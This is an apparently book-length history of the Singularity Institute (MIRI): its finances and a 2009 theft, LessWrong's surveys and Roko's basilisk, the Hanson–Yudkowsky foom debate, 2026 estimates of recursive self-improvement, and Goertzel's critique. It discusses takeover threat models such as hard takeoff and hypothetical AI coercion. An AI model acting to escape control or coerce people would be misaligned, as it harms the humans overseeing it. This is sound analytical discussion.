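Brandon Reinhart, the LessWrong reader who had tried to analyse the accounts, published a fuller version in 2011 as *SIAI*. He had no connection with the Institute and had never given it money, though he had just pledged enough to send one person to its rationality camp. He downloaded its Form 990s for 2002 to 2009, copied the figures into a spreadsheet and checked whether each year's closing balance matched the next year's opening one. The figures contradicted his expectations that the Summit lost money, that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000 a year and that the Institute relied on many small donations.

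The Institute's figures mostly added up, though one closing balance was out by less than five dollars. The balances for the end of 2005 and the start of 2006 differed by $70,179, which Reinhart traced to programme expenses that the Institute had apparently left out of one calculation. With that corrected, the Institute had about $32,000 at the end of 2004 and about $95,000 a year later. It took in more than it spent in every year he examined except 2008, when it seems to have used up a surplus from 2007. But it never built up much of a reserve, and at the end of 2009 it could not have paid for another year at the same rate of spending.

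Income from donations rose sharply in 2006 because of a few large donors. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000. Small gifts brought in far less. When Reinhart published his analysis, the Institute's Facebook fundraising page had collected $9,606 in all, and a staff member was asking readers to help it past $10,000.

Depending on large donors was a risk to the Institute, because losing one could force it to cut its work. It also affected what small donors could expect to achieve. If Thiel would have made up any shortfall, a $100 gift mainly saved him $100 rather than paying for more research or a conference. The tax returns showed how much the large donors gave, but not what they would have done if others had given less.

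From 2006 Yudkowsky drew a salary instead of research grants. The Institute's total officer pay jumped in 2006 and then fell each year, even as donations grew. Yudkowsky's base salary rose by 20% in 2008, and the return for 2009 put it at $95,550. He explained that the payroll company had wrongly counted his January 2010 pay in the 2009 tax year. His explanation fits the figures, since an extra month adds 8.3% to a year's pay and *SIAI Fundraising* had shown a rise of 7.8%. Without the extra month, he earned about $88,000.

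Reinhart had made a much worse mistake in the draft, reading an $83,934 expense listed beside Yudkowsky's writing for LessWrong as a payment on top of his salary. The two came to about $180,000, a large part of what the Institute raised that year. One past donor called this the worst thing he had ever learned about the Institute. Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his normal salary. Reinhart realised he had counted some of the money twice, corrected the draft and apologised. Even a careful amateur can easily misread a charity's tax return, but publishing the analysis let people who knew the facts correct it.

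Some readers thought even the correct salary was too high. One argued that a man who asked others to sacrifice for humanity's survival should accept less himself and leave the difference for research. Reinhart thought it fair to compare Yudkowsky with professional programmers, who could earn more. That comparison shows what he gave up by staying, but it is little help in judging the value of the research donors were funding.

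### The theft of 2009

The largest irregularity came to light in November 2009, when Amy Willey Labenz, who had joined the Institute as an intern two months earlier, found discrepancies in its accounts. The Institute concluded that a former contractor had been stealing from it. The loss it reported to the tax authority was $118,803, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080 and considerably more than the figure in an early report.

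The contractor had needed access to the accounts to do the job, and nobody had been watching closely enough. The Institute pressed criminal charges instead of suing, partly to deter others. In spring 2011, a commenter who seemed to know the case wrote on *SIAI Fundraising* that the Institute had not recovered most of the money. It later got some back through legal action, according to the *Timeline*, which gives no amount.

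The Institute made several changes:

- It limited full access to the accounts to its president and its chief operating officer.
- Board members could check the accounts online at any time, and they went through the transactions at monthly meetings.
- Three major recent donors joined Yudkowsky and the president, Michael Vassar, on a largely new board.
- Willey Labenz became chief compliance officer in December 2009 and chief operating officer the following April.

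Putting major donors on the board was a sensible precaution, since they had good reason to check where their money went. But it also made the Institute depend on the same few people for both its income and its oversight.

Readers disagreed about what the theft implied. One commenter on *SIAI* argued that stealing computer code is not much harder than stealing from a bank account, and that an organisation working on AGI should protect its research as strictly as a laboratory protects the most dangerous germs. Another replied that Yudkowsky's AI research was separate from the rest of the Institute and that people more often criticised Yudkowsky for being too secretive. This second commenter agreed, however, that one failure of internal controls is real evidence of more to come. The Institute had no dangerous AI to steal in 2009, so the immediate harm was financial. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell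 still counted the theft against the Institute in his 2012 critique.

### Why Reinhart decided to give

Reinhart still found the Institute's spending "highly efficient", since its programmes had grown while its officers' pay had fallen. He noted that its budget was small enough for LessWrong's readers to make a real difference. The Summit impressed him most. He reasoned that because it paid for itself, it could attract donors and researchers without taking money from the Institute's other work.

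He also thought the Summit would make the public less frightened of ideas about superintelligence, a view he based on Yudkowsky's scale of future shock. But familiarity would not persuade people who understood the ideas and thought them false, and the publicity could draw more people into building AGI.

The tax returns gave Reinhart good reason to think that the Institute would spend his money on salaries and events, but little reason to think that this spending would make a catastrophe less likely. He acknowledged that "tax documents can only tell us so much" and suggested asking the Institute what it would do with more money, what its researchers were working on and how donors could verify the value of that work. He also advised it to save more, itemise its programme costs and consider moving somewhere cheaper.

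Reinhart decided to give more than he had pledged before he had answers to those questions, and had only to settle on an amount that would not annoy his wife. His decision was reasonable for someone who already believed in the danger and had mainly feared that the Institute wasted its money. A reader who doubted the research itself could accept every figure in the analysis and still decide not to donate.

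## Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and rationality training, 2006–2013

Reinhart wrote for the readers of LessWrong, who by then included the Institute's staff, donors and critics. Yudkowsky had hoped since 2003 to attract talented people by writing about rationality. He began with essays that readers could accept without having any opinion about AI. "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning" came out in 2003, and "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation", about what it takes for a theory to explain something, followed in January 2005.

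A charity concerned with AI had good reasons to teach people how to reason. Its argument had several unfamiliar steps, and someone who rejects any idea resembling science fiction would not follow it to the end. The charity also wanted very able researchers, and people who enjoy reading long essays about probability are a sensible group to recruit from. But Yudkowsky was teaching standards of good reasoning while raising money for a conclusion he had already reached, and his readers could easily accept the conclusion along with the standards.

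### From a blog to a forum

In November 2006, Robin Hanson launched Overcoming Bias, a blog about cognitive bias, or systematic errors in judgement. He and Yudkowsky were its main writers. Yudkowsky's long series of posts, which he finished in April 2009, became known as the Sequences. They start with evidence and self-deception and go on to the dangers of AI.

In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong to host these essays and other people's posts, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. LessWrong was never independent of the charity. In 2013 MIRI still maintained the site, with help from the company Trike Apps, and salaried MIRI staff wrote much of its core content.

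Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and each member's total score was called karma. Of the 1,636 people who answered the site's 2013 survey, about half had never written anything there, and 103 had posted in Main, the more prominent of the site's two sections. A year earlier, 102 of 1,195 respondents had posted in Main, so the audience was growing while the number of leading authors stayed about the same.

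Members upvote clear writing, but they also upvote views they agree with, and a karma score doesn't show which of the two earned it. In 2012 the site had a "troll toll", which took karma from anyone who replied to a heavily downvoted comment. This discouraged pointless quarrels, but also discussion of unpopular views. Among survey respondents, 178 were in favour of the toll and 194 were against it.

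Members also shared a vocabulary. "Inferential distance" meant the number of steps between what a speaker takes for granted and what the listener already accepts. "Shut up and multiply" meant working out the expected value and acting on it even if the answer felt wrong. Such terms save time among people who know them. But "inferential distance", like Yudkowsky's shock levels, makes it tempting to assume that someone who disagrees is merely at an earlier stage of understanding.

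### Testing the readers' judgement

Members often attached probabilities to their beliefs, which made it possible to check their calibration. A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. Scott Alexander, one of the site's most popular writers, ran its surveys from 2011 to 2013 under the name Yvain and included a calibration question each year.

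In 2011 he asked people when Isaac Newton published the *Principia* and how sure they were of their answers. *2011 Survey Results* reports that the average confidence was 34.3% and that 41.9% of people were right, so the group was slightly underconfident. Those who were more than 50% sure did very well, except that 28.6% of those who claimed complete certainty were wrong.

In 2012 Alexander asked for the year of Thomas Bayes's birth, to within 20 years. Only 17% of the people who were about 50% sure of their answer got it right. He called the results "atrocious" and found that members with at least two years on the site and 100 karma had done no better. Respondents also did badly on the 2013 question, about the population of Europe.

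Commenters objected that one question can't measure calibration, because a question that is harder than it looks will make everyone seem overconfident. Bayes's essay came out after his death, when he would have been 62, so people who worked back from its date tended to guess that he was born later than he was. Some readers in 2013 may have given the population of the European Union, about 508 million, instead of the continent's 739 million. These objections are fair, and they apply equally to the good result of 2011. With one question a year, the surveys give little reason to trust these readers' probabilities more than other people's, a doubt that Karnofsky also raised in 2012. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is also much harder than guessing when Bayes was born.

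### What the readers believed about AI

The surveys also asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. One option was "Unfriendly AI", meaning a superintelligence with goals that conflict with ours. The yearly response counts come from *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024).

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 |
| Named unfriendly AI as the likeliest disaster | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
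| Named an engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23% | 22.8% |
| Came to the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story | 18% | 22.1% | 24.4% |

On a forum that the Institute's founder had created, only about one respondent in seven thought AI was the most likely cause of such a disaster. In 2012 and 2013, AI came third, behind engineered pandemics and environmental collapse.

Respondents who named a different risk as the most likely could still take AI seriously. The median respondent in 2011 gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without a disaster on this scale, which leaves 20% for all such disasters together. Someone with that estimate who thought a pandemic likelier than AI could still give AI almost 10%. At that probability, an AI disaster this century would be unlikely but still worth spending a lot of money to prevent. Respondents' median guess for the date of the Singularity moved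 later, from 2067 in 2009 to 2080 in 2011 and 2089 in 2013.

Among 822 respondents to the 2011 survey, those with stronger ties to the community were more likely to name unfriendly AI, thought a catastrophe more probable and expected the Singularity sooner. A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* measured these ties by combining respondents' karma, time in the community and how much of the Sequences they had read.

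The Sequences may have persuaded people, but the same pattern would appear if readers who found the AI material silly left and those who liked it stayed. Many people did leave or lose interest. In 2013 only about 40% of respondents said they had also taken the previous year's survey. Separating the two explanations would require surveying the same people before and after they read the essays.

### What the readers gave

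In 2013, 1,191 respondents said how much they gave each year to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that grew out of MIRI. The average was $307, or about $366,000 in total, and at least three-quarters gave nothing. The standard deviation was $4,205, which means at least one person must have reported giving more than $57,000. A few people therefore supplied most of the money, much as in the Institute's tax returns. The low giving among the rest is not surprising, since two-fifths of the respondents were students and the median income among those who reported one was $37,000.

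Donations also varied with whether people belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and estimates of impact to decide where to give money and effort. Respondents who considered themselves effective altruists gave the two organisations an average of $800, compared with $53 for everyone else. By my rough calculation, they gave nearly nine-tenths of the money, though a couple of very large gifts could account for much of the gap between the averages.

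The LessWrong and effective altruism communities overlapped from the start. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, LessWrong was among the top three places where respondents had first heard of effective altruism, and MIRI was the fourth-largest target of their donations, behind three charities that GiveWell recommended.

### From reader to supporter

The Visiting Fellows programme, which the Institute started in 2009, was the most direct route from the forum to the charity. Fellows spent several weeks there working on Friendly AI and rationality. Many had first come across the Institute through LessWrong, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and the programme became one of its main ways of finding researchers. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the blog Common Sense Atheism, arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. In the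 2011 survey, more respondents had come to LessWrong from his blog than from any other.

Many more people arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online novel in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. Yudkowsky published the first chapter in February 2010, and wrote the first 63 chapters in his spare time while working on the rationality book he had planned since 2003. Early readers found the book's drafts unexciting, and he suspected that writing the novel had used up the energy that should have gone into the book. But the novel attracted people, as the book was meant to do. By 2013 it had brought in 400 of the survey's respondents, compared with 241 who came through a friend.

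The *Timeline* reports that at least four major donors in 2013 had first encountered MIRI through the story. It doesn't give the amounts, and the story may not have been why they donated. Still, MIRI depended on a few large gifts, so four major donors mattered a great deal.

In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous donor wrote that conversations on LessWrong had convinced them that Friendly AI was more pressing than their earlier concerns. They then read MIRI's blog and papers and checked some facts, but called this "largely sanity-checking after I had been convinced to donate". Reinhart did the reverse, starting with the accounts. MIRI picked the story for publication, so it may not be typical, but it shows how trust in a forum could carry over to the charity that ran it.

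2013 was MIRI's best fundraising year up to then. That summer, several large donors offered to match gifts up to $200,000, and the appeal reached that limit. In *2013 summer matching challenge* (2013), MIRI told donors that early that year it had moved from building a movement to doing research, and it listed six major new papers.

By then a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), was offering workshops on reasoning and making decisions. The Institute had announced CFAR in May 2012, after running it as the "Rationality Group". Yudkowsky used his Harry Potter story to ask for donations to CFAR. In the 2013 survey, 105 respondents reported attending a full workshop and another 40 reported taking a shorter class.

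Attendance figures can't show whether the workshops improved anyone's judgement. People who give up several days to work on their reasoning probably differ from other readers before they arrive, and people who have paid for a course like to think it helped. In a convincing test, researchers would choose participants at random from suitable applicants, then compare them a year later with those not chosen. They would also need to measure something like the accuracy of people's forecasts, not just how rational they feel.

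### Does Bayes' rule lead to AI risk?

Someone can accept everything in Yudkowsky's essays on Bayes and still think an AI catastrophe very unlikely. Suppose two readers consider three independent pieces of evidence, and both judge each piece to be three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Together these multiply the odds by 27. A reader who began with a probability of one in 1,000 ends at about 2.6%, while one who began at one in ten ends at 75%. Both have applied the rule correctly, and they disagree because they started from different probabilities.

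Neither starting point is absurd. The first reader might have noticed that people have often predicted the end of the world and that no new technology has yet caused it. The second might have reasoned that humans dominate other animals largely because we are cleverer, and that nothing much cleverer than us has existed before. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which comparison to start from.

Which evidence a reader sees can matter as much. If there are also three equally strong pieces of evidence against the danger, seeing all six leaves a reader's odds unchanged, while seeing only the first three multiplies them by 27. LessWrong's readers were more likely to come across the case for the danger, because the site's founder had spent years developing that case and used it to raise money.

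A careful Bayesian would account for this and give little weight to the fact that Yudkowsky's essays exist. A reader may still learn a lot from their content, but only if the reader can check the steps instead of being impressed by the essays' quality.

In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied. Before he released the results, a commenter on *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* predicted the average answers for each organisation, evidently thinking that where people worked would help predict their estimates. Readers of *Existential risk from AI survey results* later discussed whether people with high estimates had been more likely to reply. Bensinger suggested that respondents might also have been influenced by knowing that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high.

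Readers' ethical views probably did more than Bayes' rule to lead people interested in reasoning to donate. In 2013, 64% of survey respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best results. For a consequentialist, a 5% chance of catastrophe can be a strong reason to act.

In 2011 the community's most committed members gave cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, a lower chance of success than newer members did, yet they were more likely to have signed up or to be considering it. One commenter suggested that committed members were more willing to act on a small chance of success after multiplying it by the size of the benefit, but also mentioned age, income and chance as possible explanations. Someone who reasons this way can donate to prevent an AI catastrophe that they think is unlikely.

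### The charge of insularity

Critics said LessWrong was a closed circle around one man. When Alexander asked respondents in 2012 to describe the site in a sentence, one wrote "EY cult" and another "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter". The membership was demographically narrow. In 2013, 89% of respondents were male, 84% were white and non-Hispanic, and their average age was 27.

A survey question about physics provides better evidence for the charge. In the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Respondents in 2012 who could solve the Schrödinger equation, the theory's basic equation, gave many-worlds an average probability of 54.3%, and those who couldn't gave it 51.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who had been in the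 community longer were more likely to believe in many-worlds. This suggests that at least some readers were probably taking Yudkowsky's word for it, and they may have done the same with AI.

Members took the problem seriously, and in 2012 they discussed posts such as "Intellectual insularity and productivity" and "How can we get more and better LW contrarians?" Yudkowsky objected to people who treat strong praise as proof of a cult, and a commenter pointed out that fans of the *Twilight* novels are just as intense. Alexander published the community's bad calibration scores along with the data, and Karnofsky's critique of the Institute appeared on LessWrong itself.

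This is a good reply to the claim that the community suppressed criticism, since cults rarely publish surveys in which most members disagree with the founder's main concern. It is a weaker reply to the claim that members relied too much on one another, because most of the people reading and voting on the criticism had learned to argue from the same essays, and inviting contrarians to join is no substitute for having independent experts check the work.

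### Roko's basilisk

Yudkowsky did suppress one discussion. On 23 July 2010 a member called Roko posted an argument that a future superintelligence, though otherwise benevolent, might punish everyone who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it. People who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to help, so the threat could influence them before the AI existed. By this logic, reading the post put the reader in danger, and people later named the idea "Roko's basilisk" after the mythical creature that kills with a look. Bensinger wrote in 2015 that Roko had meant the post as an argument against building such an AI.

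Yudkowsky pointed out an obvious weakness in the argument. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't make it exist any sooner, so it gains nothing by carrying out the threat. He also argued that such blackmail would require people to know far more about the future AI than they do.

Yudkowsky nevertheless called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for five years. Roko had reported that the idea gave someone nightmares, and Yudkowsky didn't want that to happen to others. He also worried that some version of the argument might work. The ban backfired, because it made an obscure post famous and led outsiders to think LessWrong's members believed its argument.

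There is little evidence that the basilisk frightened many people on LessWrong. Gwern Branwen, a prolific member, wrote that only a few people on the site seemed to take it very seriously, and that those who claimed to know whom it affected didn't know any such people. The ban made this harder to check, since anyone who was frightened could not discuss it there. There is clearer evidence that the basilisk damaged the site's reputation. A member who later went through Reddit comments about LessWrong found that people brought it up far more than expected, usually to mock it. The member thought it had probably made the forum much less useful as a "farm league for MIRI".

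## Hanson and Goertzel dispute the catastrophe claim, 2008–2010

Robin Hanson and Ben Goertzel addressed the Institute's main argument, which people who mocked the basilisk rarely did. Both knew the Institute well, Hanson from sharing a blog with Yudkowsky and Goertzel from having been its director of research. Both expected AGI to arrive eventually and to matter enormously. But Hanson doubted that one AI project could overtake the rest of the world, and Goertzel doubted that anyone had shown a catastrophe to be likely.

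### One AI against the world economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in blog posts, briefly in June 2008 and at length that November and December. MIRI published the posts as a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a single AI leaping far ahead of everything else in weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

Yudkowsky's case began with evolution. Cats, for example, don't redesign the natural selection that designed them. Similarly, people have used their brains to invent farming and physics without changing the brain's structure. He thought progress had never accelerated out of control because the products kept improving while the process that produced them stayed nearly the same. On the rare occasions when an invention did improve the process behind it, as sex did for evolution and science did for human thought, later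 progress was faster. He argued that an AI that could rewrite its own code would continually improve the process that produced its improvements.

He expected such an AI to be "either flat" or "FOOM". A weak one would make no progress, like a chimpanzee told to redesign its own brain, while one above some threshold would improve rapidly. According to a LessWrong summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he thought it extremely unlikely that the AI would progress at anything like a human pace.

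One objection is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and had not needed exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence. But the outline of his 2013 report on the subject, in *New report*, acknowledges that the pressure was probably increasing. If so, his answer is weaker, because the gains could have been getting harder without taking longer.

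Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Douglas Engelbart had come closer to trying it than anyone else Hanson knew. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a San Francisco audience their first computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. He was right about what computers would become, and he had a skilled team. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without becoming especially productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need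 thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of toolmakers and users.

Hanson also looked at how growth had sped up with the first humans, farming and industry. Farming and industry left much smaller gaps between the leaders and everyone else than the earliest innovations in the history of life had. He thought the gaps shrank mainly because information leaked to competitors, who copied what worked.

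In a later essay, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson still expected the world economy to go through a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. After that, the economy might double every few months, compared with every 15 years now. An economist at Econlib agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

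The two men disagreed mainly about who would have the new abilities. If the abilities spread through the economy, a dangerous AI would face rivals of similar strength, and people would have some time to correct mistakes. If only one project had them, the outcome would depend entirely on the goals the builders had given their AI, which was the problem the Institute existed to address.

Hanson thought history was evidence against Yudkowsky's theory. Farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates about as dramatically as the arrival of humans did, although neither changed the brain. Writing didn't cause farming either, since few early farmers could write and the writing that existed did little to help them grow crops. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his account, and admitted that he hadn't thought of farming as a major innovation.

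Yudkowsky also objected to the comparison with farming, because he thought a self-improving machine was too different for the comparison to be useful. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because we know what it does to the nerves. Yudkowsky wanted the second kind of reasoning for AI. But chemists can predict what a new poison will do because they have studied many similar molecules, and nobody in 2008 had studied a self-improving AI. Hanson could point out that economists had been testing his concepts for decades.

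### The return on each improvement

A simple equation shows what the two sides needed to know. Let A be an AI's ability to do AI research:

**rate of improvement = k × A^r**

Here k sets the starting speed and r is the return, meaning how much each improvement helps find the next. If r is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes ten years.

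| Return (r) | Years taken by the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 14, 20, 28 | Growth continues but slows down |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 10, 7, 5, 3.5 | Explosive growth |

With a return of 1.5, the doubling times add up to only about 34 years, however many doublings there are. Mathematically, the AI's ability becomes infinite at that point. In reality, some physical limit would stop the growth, though perhaps not until the AI had far surpassed us.

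Yudkowsky gave his own version of this in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he rewrote a curve that depends on time, y = F(t), as dy/dt = F(y), so that the current level determines the rate of growth. His example in the debate was a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed. If the speed instead rises in proportion to the distance covered, the straight line on the graph becomes an exponential curve. But exponential growth is only the middle row of the table, and feedback doesn't produce an explosion unless the return is above 1.

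Yudkowsky accepted that most AIs would not take off. A compiler, which translates a program into a form the computer can run, can be set to speed up its own code, but it soon runs out of improvements to make. Hanson replied that this left open which AIs would take off.

"Flat or foom" also looks too simple given the table. With a return a little below 1, an AI could improve for decades at a pace people would find normal. A return above 1 would produce a takeoff within weeks only if the start were also fast. For example, if the first doubling took four days, the whole explosive series would be over in about two weeks. The equation doesn't cover whether one company or the whole world would own the AI.

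By 2013 Yudkowsky himself was treating the return as the central question. In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (2013), he called it the return on "cognitive reinvestment" and still considered the minimum conditions for a takeoff highly uncertain.

### What the evidence shows in 2026

Economists can now attempt a rough estimate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing. Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The condition multiplies three quantities:

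**algorithmic progress per unit of research effort × research effort gained per unit of AI ability × AI ability gained per unit of algorithmic progress > 1**

They set the first quantity to 1, since research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms had both been roughly tripling each year. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' results on many tests on a single scale. On their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. The loop therefore sustains itself if seven more points triple research effort again, which means each point must increase research effort by roughly 15%. Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

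They estimated the actual figure at about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. But the fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%.

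An average over 16 points can also hide a change. If the gain really was fourfold and the first ten points added 2% each, the last six must have added about 22% each, well above the threshold. If the gain was twofold and the first ten points still added 2% each, the last six added about 9% each. So the conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining depends a good deal on a staff survey and on how quickly the returns have been rising. The economists think the returns are rising and don't rule out that they will cross the threshold soon.

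The developers have published other measurements, also self-reported:

- Anthropic said that the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- It also said that in April 2026 its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time at making research decisions, compared with 50% for its 2025 models.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI models to write code had grown 100-fold in six months.

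These companies sell the models they are measuring. Even if the figures are accurate, more code isn't necessarily better research, and OpenAI's figure measures what it spends rather than what it gets back. AI is clearly doing much more of the work, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this alone doesn't show a sustained process in which each round of improvements makes the next one easier.

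Bottlenecks could also break the loop. If two parts of training each use half the computing, and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one of them, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this sort. AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. By one estimate, a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments, so a million AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for chips.

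In Yudkowsky's favour, the evidence supports the claim that AI can speed up AI research, and that this effect grows as models improve. The evidence fits his picture of one program rewriting itself less well, because the improvement so far comes from companies with many people, models and computers. That difference may not matter, since *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that his idea was distinctive because the system increases its capacity to improve, and a company can do that too. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* goes further, using "recursive self-improvement" even where people still do almost all the work.

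Yudkowsky's "flat or foom" prediction has held up worse. Models have each made researchers somewhat more productive, so progress has been neither flat nor explosive. He could answer that people still do an essential part of the work, so nobody has yet tested an AI that improves itself without them.

Hanson's example of Engelbart is somewhat less convincing now that companies seem to be building tools that help them build better tools. His main claim, that the gains will spread, is unresolved. Anthropic and OpenAI both report faster research, so neither is alone in having this ability. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that a self-sustaining acceleration could turn a small lead in skill into a large gap in power, and we can't tell from productivity measurements whether competitors would catch up.

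About 15 years after the debate, a LessWrong review called *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions that could already be checked and gave Hanson a slight lead. One reason was that modern AI has needed enormous computing power, while Yudkowsky had expected good algorithms to do much more with little. Commenters pointed out that Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to type human knowledge into a computer by hand, and that general learning methods had succeeded instead. Yudkowsky has since conceded that these methods advanced faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued for. The reviewer complained most about how hard it was to find clear predictions by either man in 700 pages.

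Hanson still thought in 2019 that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that people would know more about the problem later, and that money already spent would not be available then. Waiting is sensible if warning signs appear years in advance, but it would be disastrous if Yudkowsky was right about a transition taking weeks or hours. The measurements of 2026 are the kind of later knowledge Hanson had in mind, and they give some reason to stop waiting even on his view.

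### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's role at the Institute had been smaller than his title suggested. Goertzel (2010) recalled in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that the only research he directed there was OpenCog, the AGI project that the Institute and his company Novamente had paid to start. The Institute lost interest in OpenCog after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as its leader. Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser and still praised the Singularity Summits.

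Goertzel wrote the essay in October 2010 because people influenced by the Institute had filled the comments on his blog. Several hoped that OpenCog would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody, and one compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust.

Goertzel called the view behind these comments the "Scary Idea" and summarised it as the claim that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity in the worst case, but not that this was highly likely. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the claim, and asked readers to send him a link if there was one.

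So he put the argument together himself, from things he had often heard the Institute's supporters say:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
- A "hard takeoff", in which an AGI rapidly improves itself, is fairly likely once it reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
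- Unless the AGI was provably Friendly at the start, a hard takeoff would probably leave it with no respect for people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the four claims together implied the conclusion, but he found only the one about random minds reasonably plausible. That claim now seems less relevant, because nobody picks minds at random. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* noted that the most successful systems rely heavily on imitating people. This makes them less alien than the argument supposed, although a machine can learn to write like a kind person without caring about anyone.

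Goertzel answered that human values have changed throughout history and survived, so they can't be very fragile. A LessWrong reader thought he had misunderstood the main worry, which was that programmers would underestimate how complicated human values are and so fail to put them into the machine in the first place. If that is right, the long history of human values is little comfort, since people never had to program them into one another.

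Goertzel considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point. Progress so far has been closer to this than to a sudden leap. But Cunningham and colleagues describe how he could still be wrong. An AI might become very good at improving algorithms, which a computer can check quickly, while staying mediocre at other work. The acceleration could then begin before the AI had obviously matched people in general ability.

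He said he had no strong view on how a hard takeoff would end if the AGI seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was. No such takeoff has happened as of 2026, so the question can't yet be answered from evidence.

LessWrong readers discussed the essay under a post called *Ben Goertzel* (2010). One questioned Goertzel's claim that Bostrom also rejected the Scary Idea, quoting a passage that showed only that Bostrom urged caution. Others shared Goertzel's frustration, including one who kept asking for documents that would explain the danger and remained unconvinced. A follow-up post, "What I would like the SIAI to publish", appeared three days after the essay.

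The Institute's 2010 summary of its case gave reasons to worry, but said that the speed of an intelligence explosion was hard to estimate. In January 2012 its director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a public exchange with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* started from what the two agreed on, including that humans are on a risky course in general. Yudkowsky's report on returns followed in 2013. Goertzel's complaint is now somewhat weaker on takeoff, because economists can write down the condition for one and try to measure its parts. But takeoff is only one step of the argument, and a good theory of it still wouldn't show that catastrophe is "highly likely".

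Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because a proof applies to the real world only through assumptions about physics, which might be wrong, and "safe" is too vague to define mathematically. Some mathematical designs came close. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine rewrites its own code only after proving the change beneficial, and Goertzel had sketched a cautious design called GOLEM, but he admitted that GOLEM would need far too much computing power to be practical. The difficulty of proof is a good reason to look for other kinds of safety, but it doesn't make an unproven machine safer, and someone who believed the Scary Idea could take it as a reason not to build one at all.

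Goertzel thought that stopping AGI development would be a terrible mistake, because AGI could cure diseases and people die every day without it. He joked that avoiding AGI on speculative grounds amounted to "killing my grandma". Yudkowsky had similarly counted the daily deaths in 2000, when he was arguing for haste. Goertzel also had a financial interest in this view because he was raising money for OpenCog, and the Institute had an interest in donors believing the opposite.

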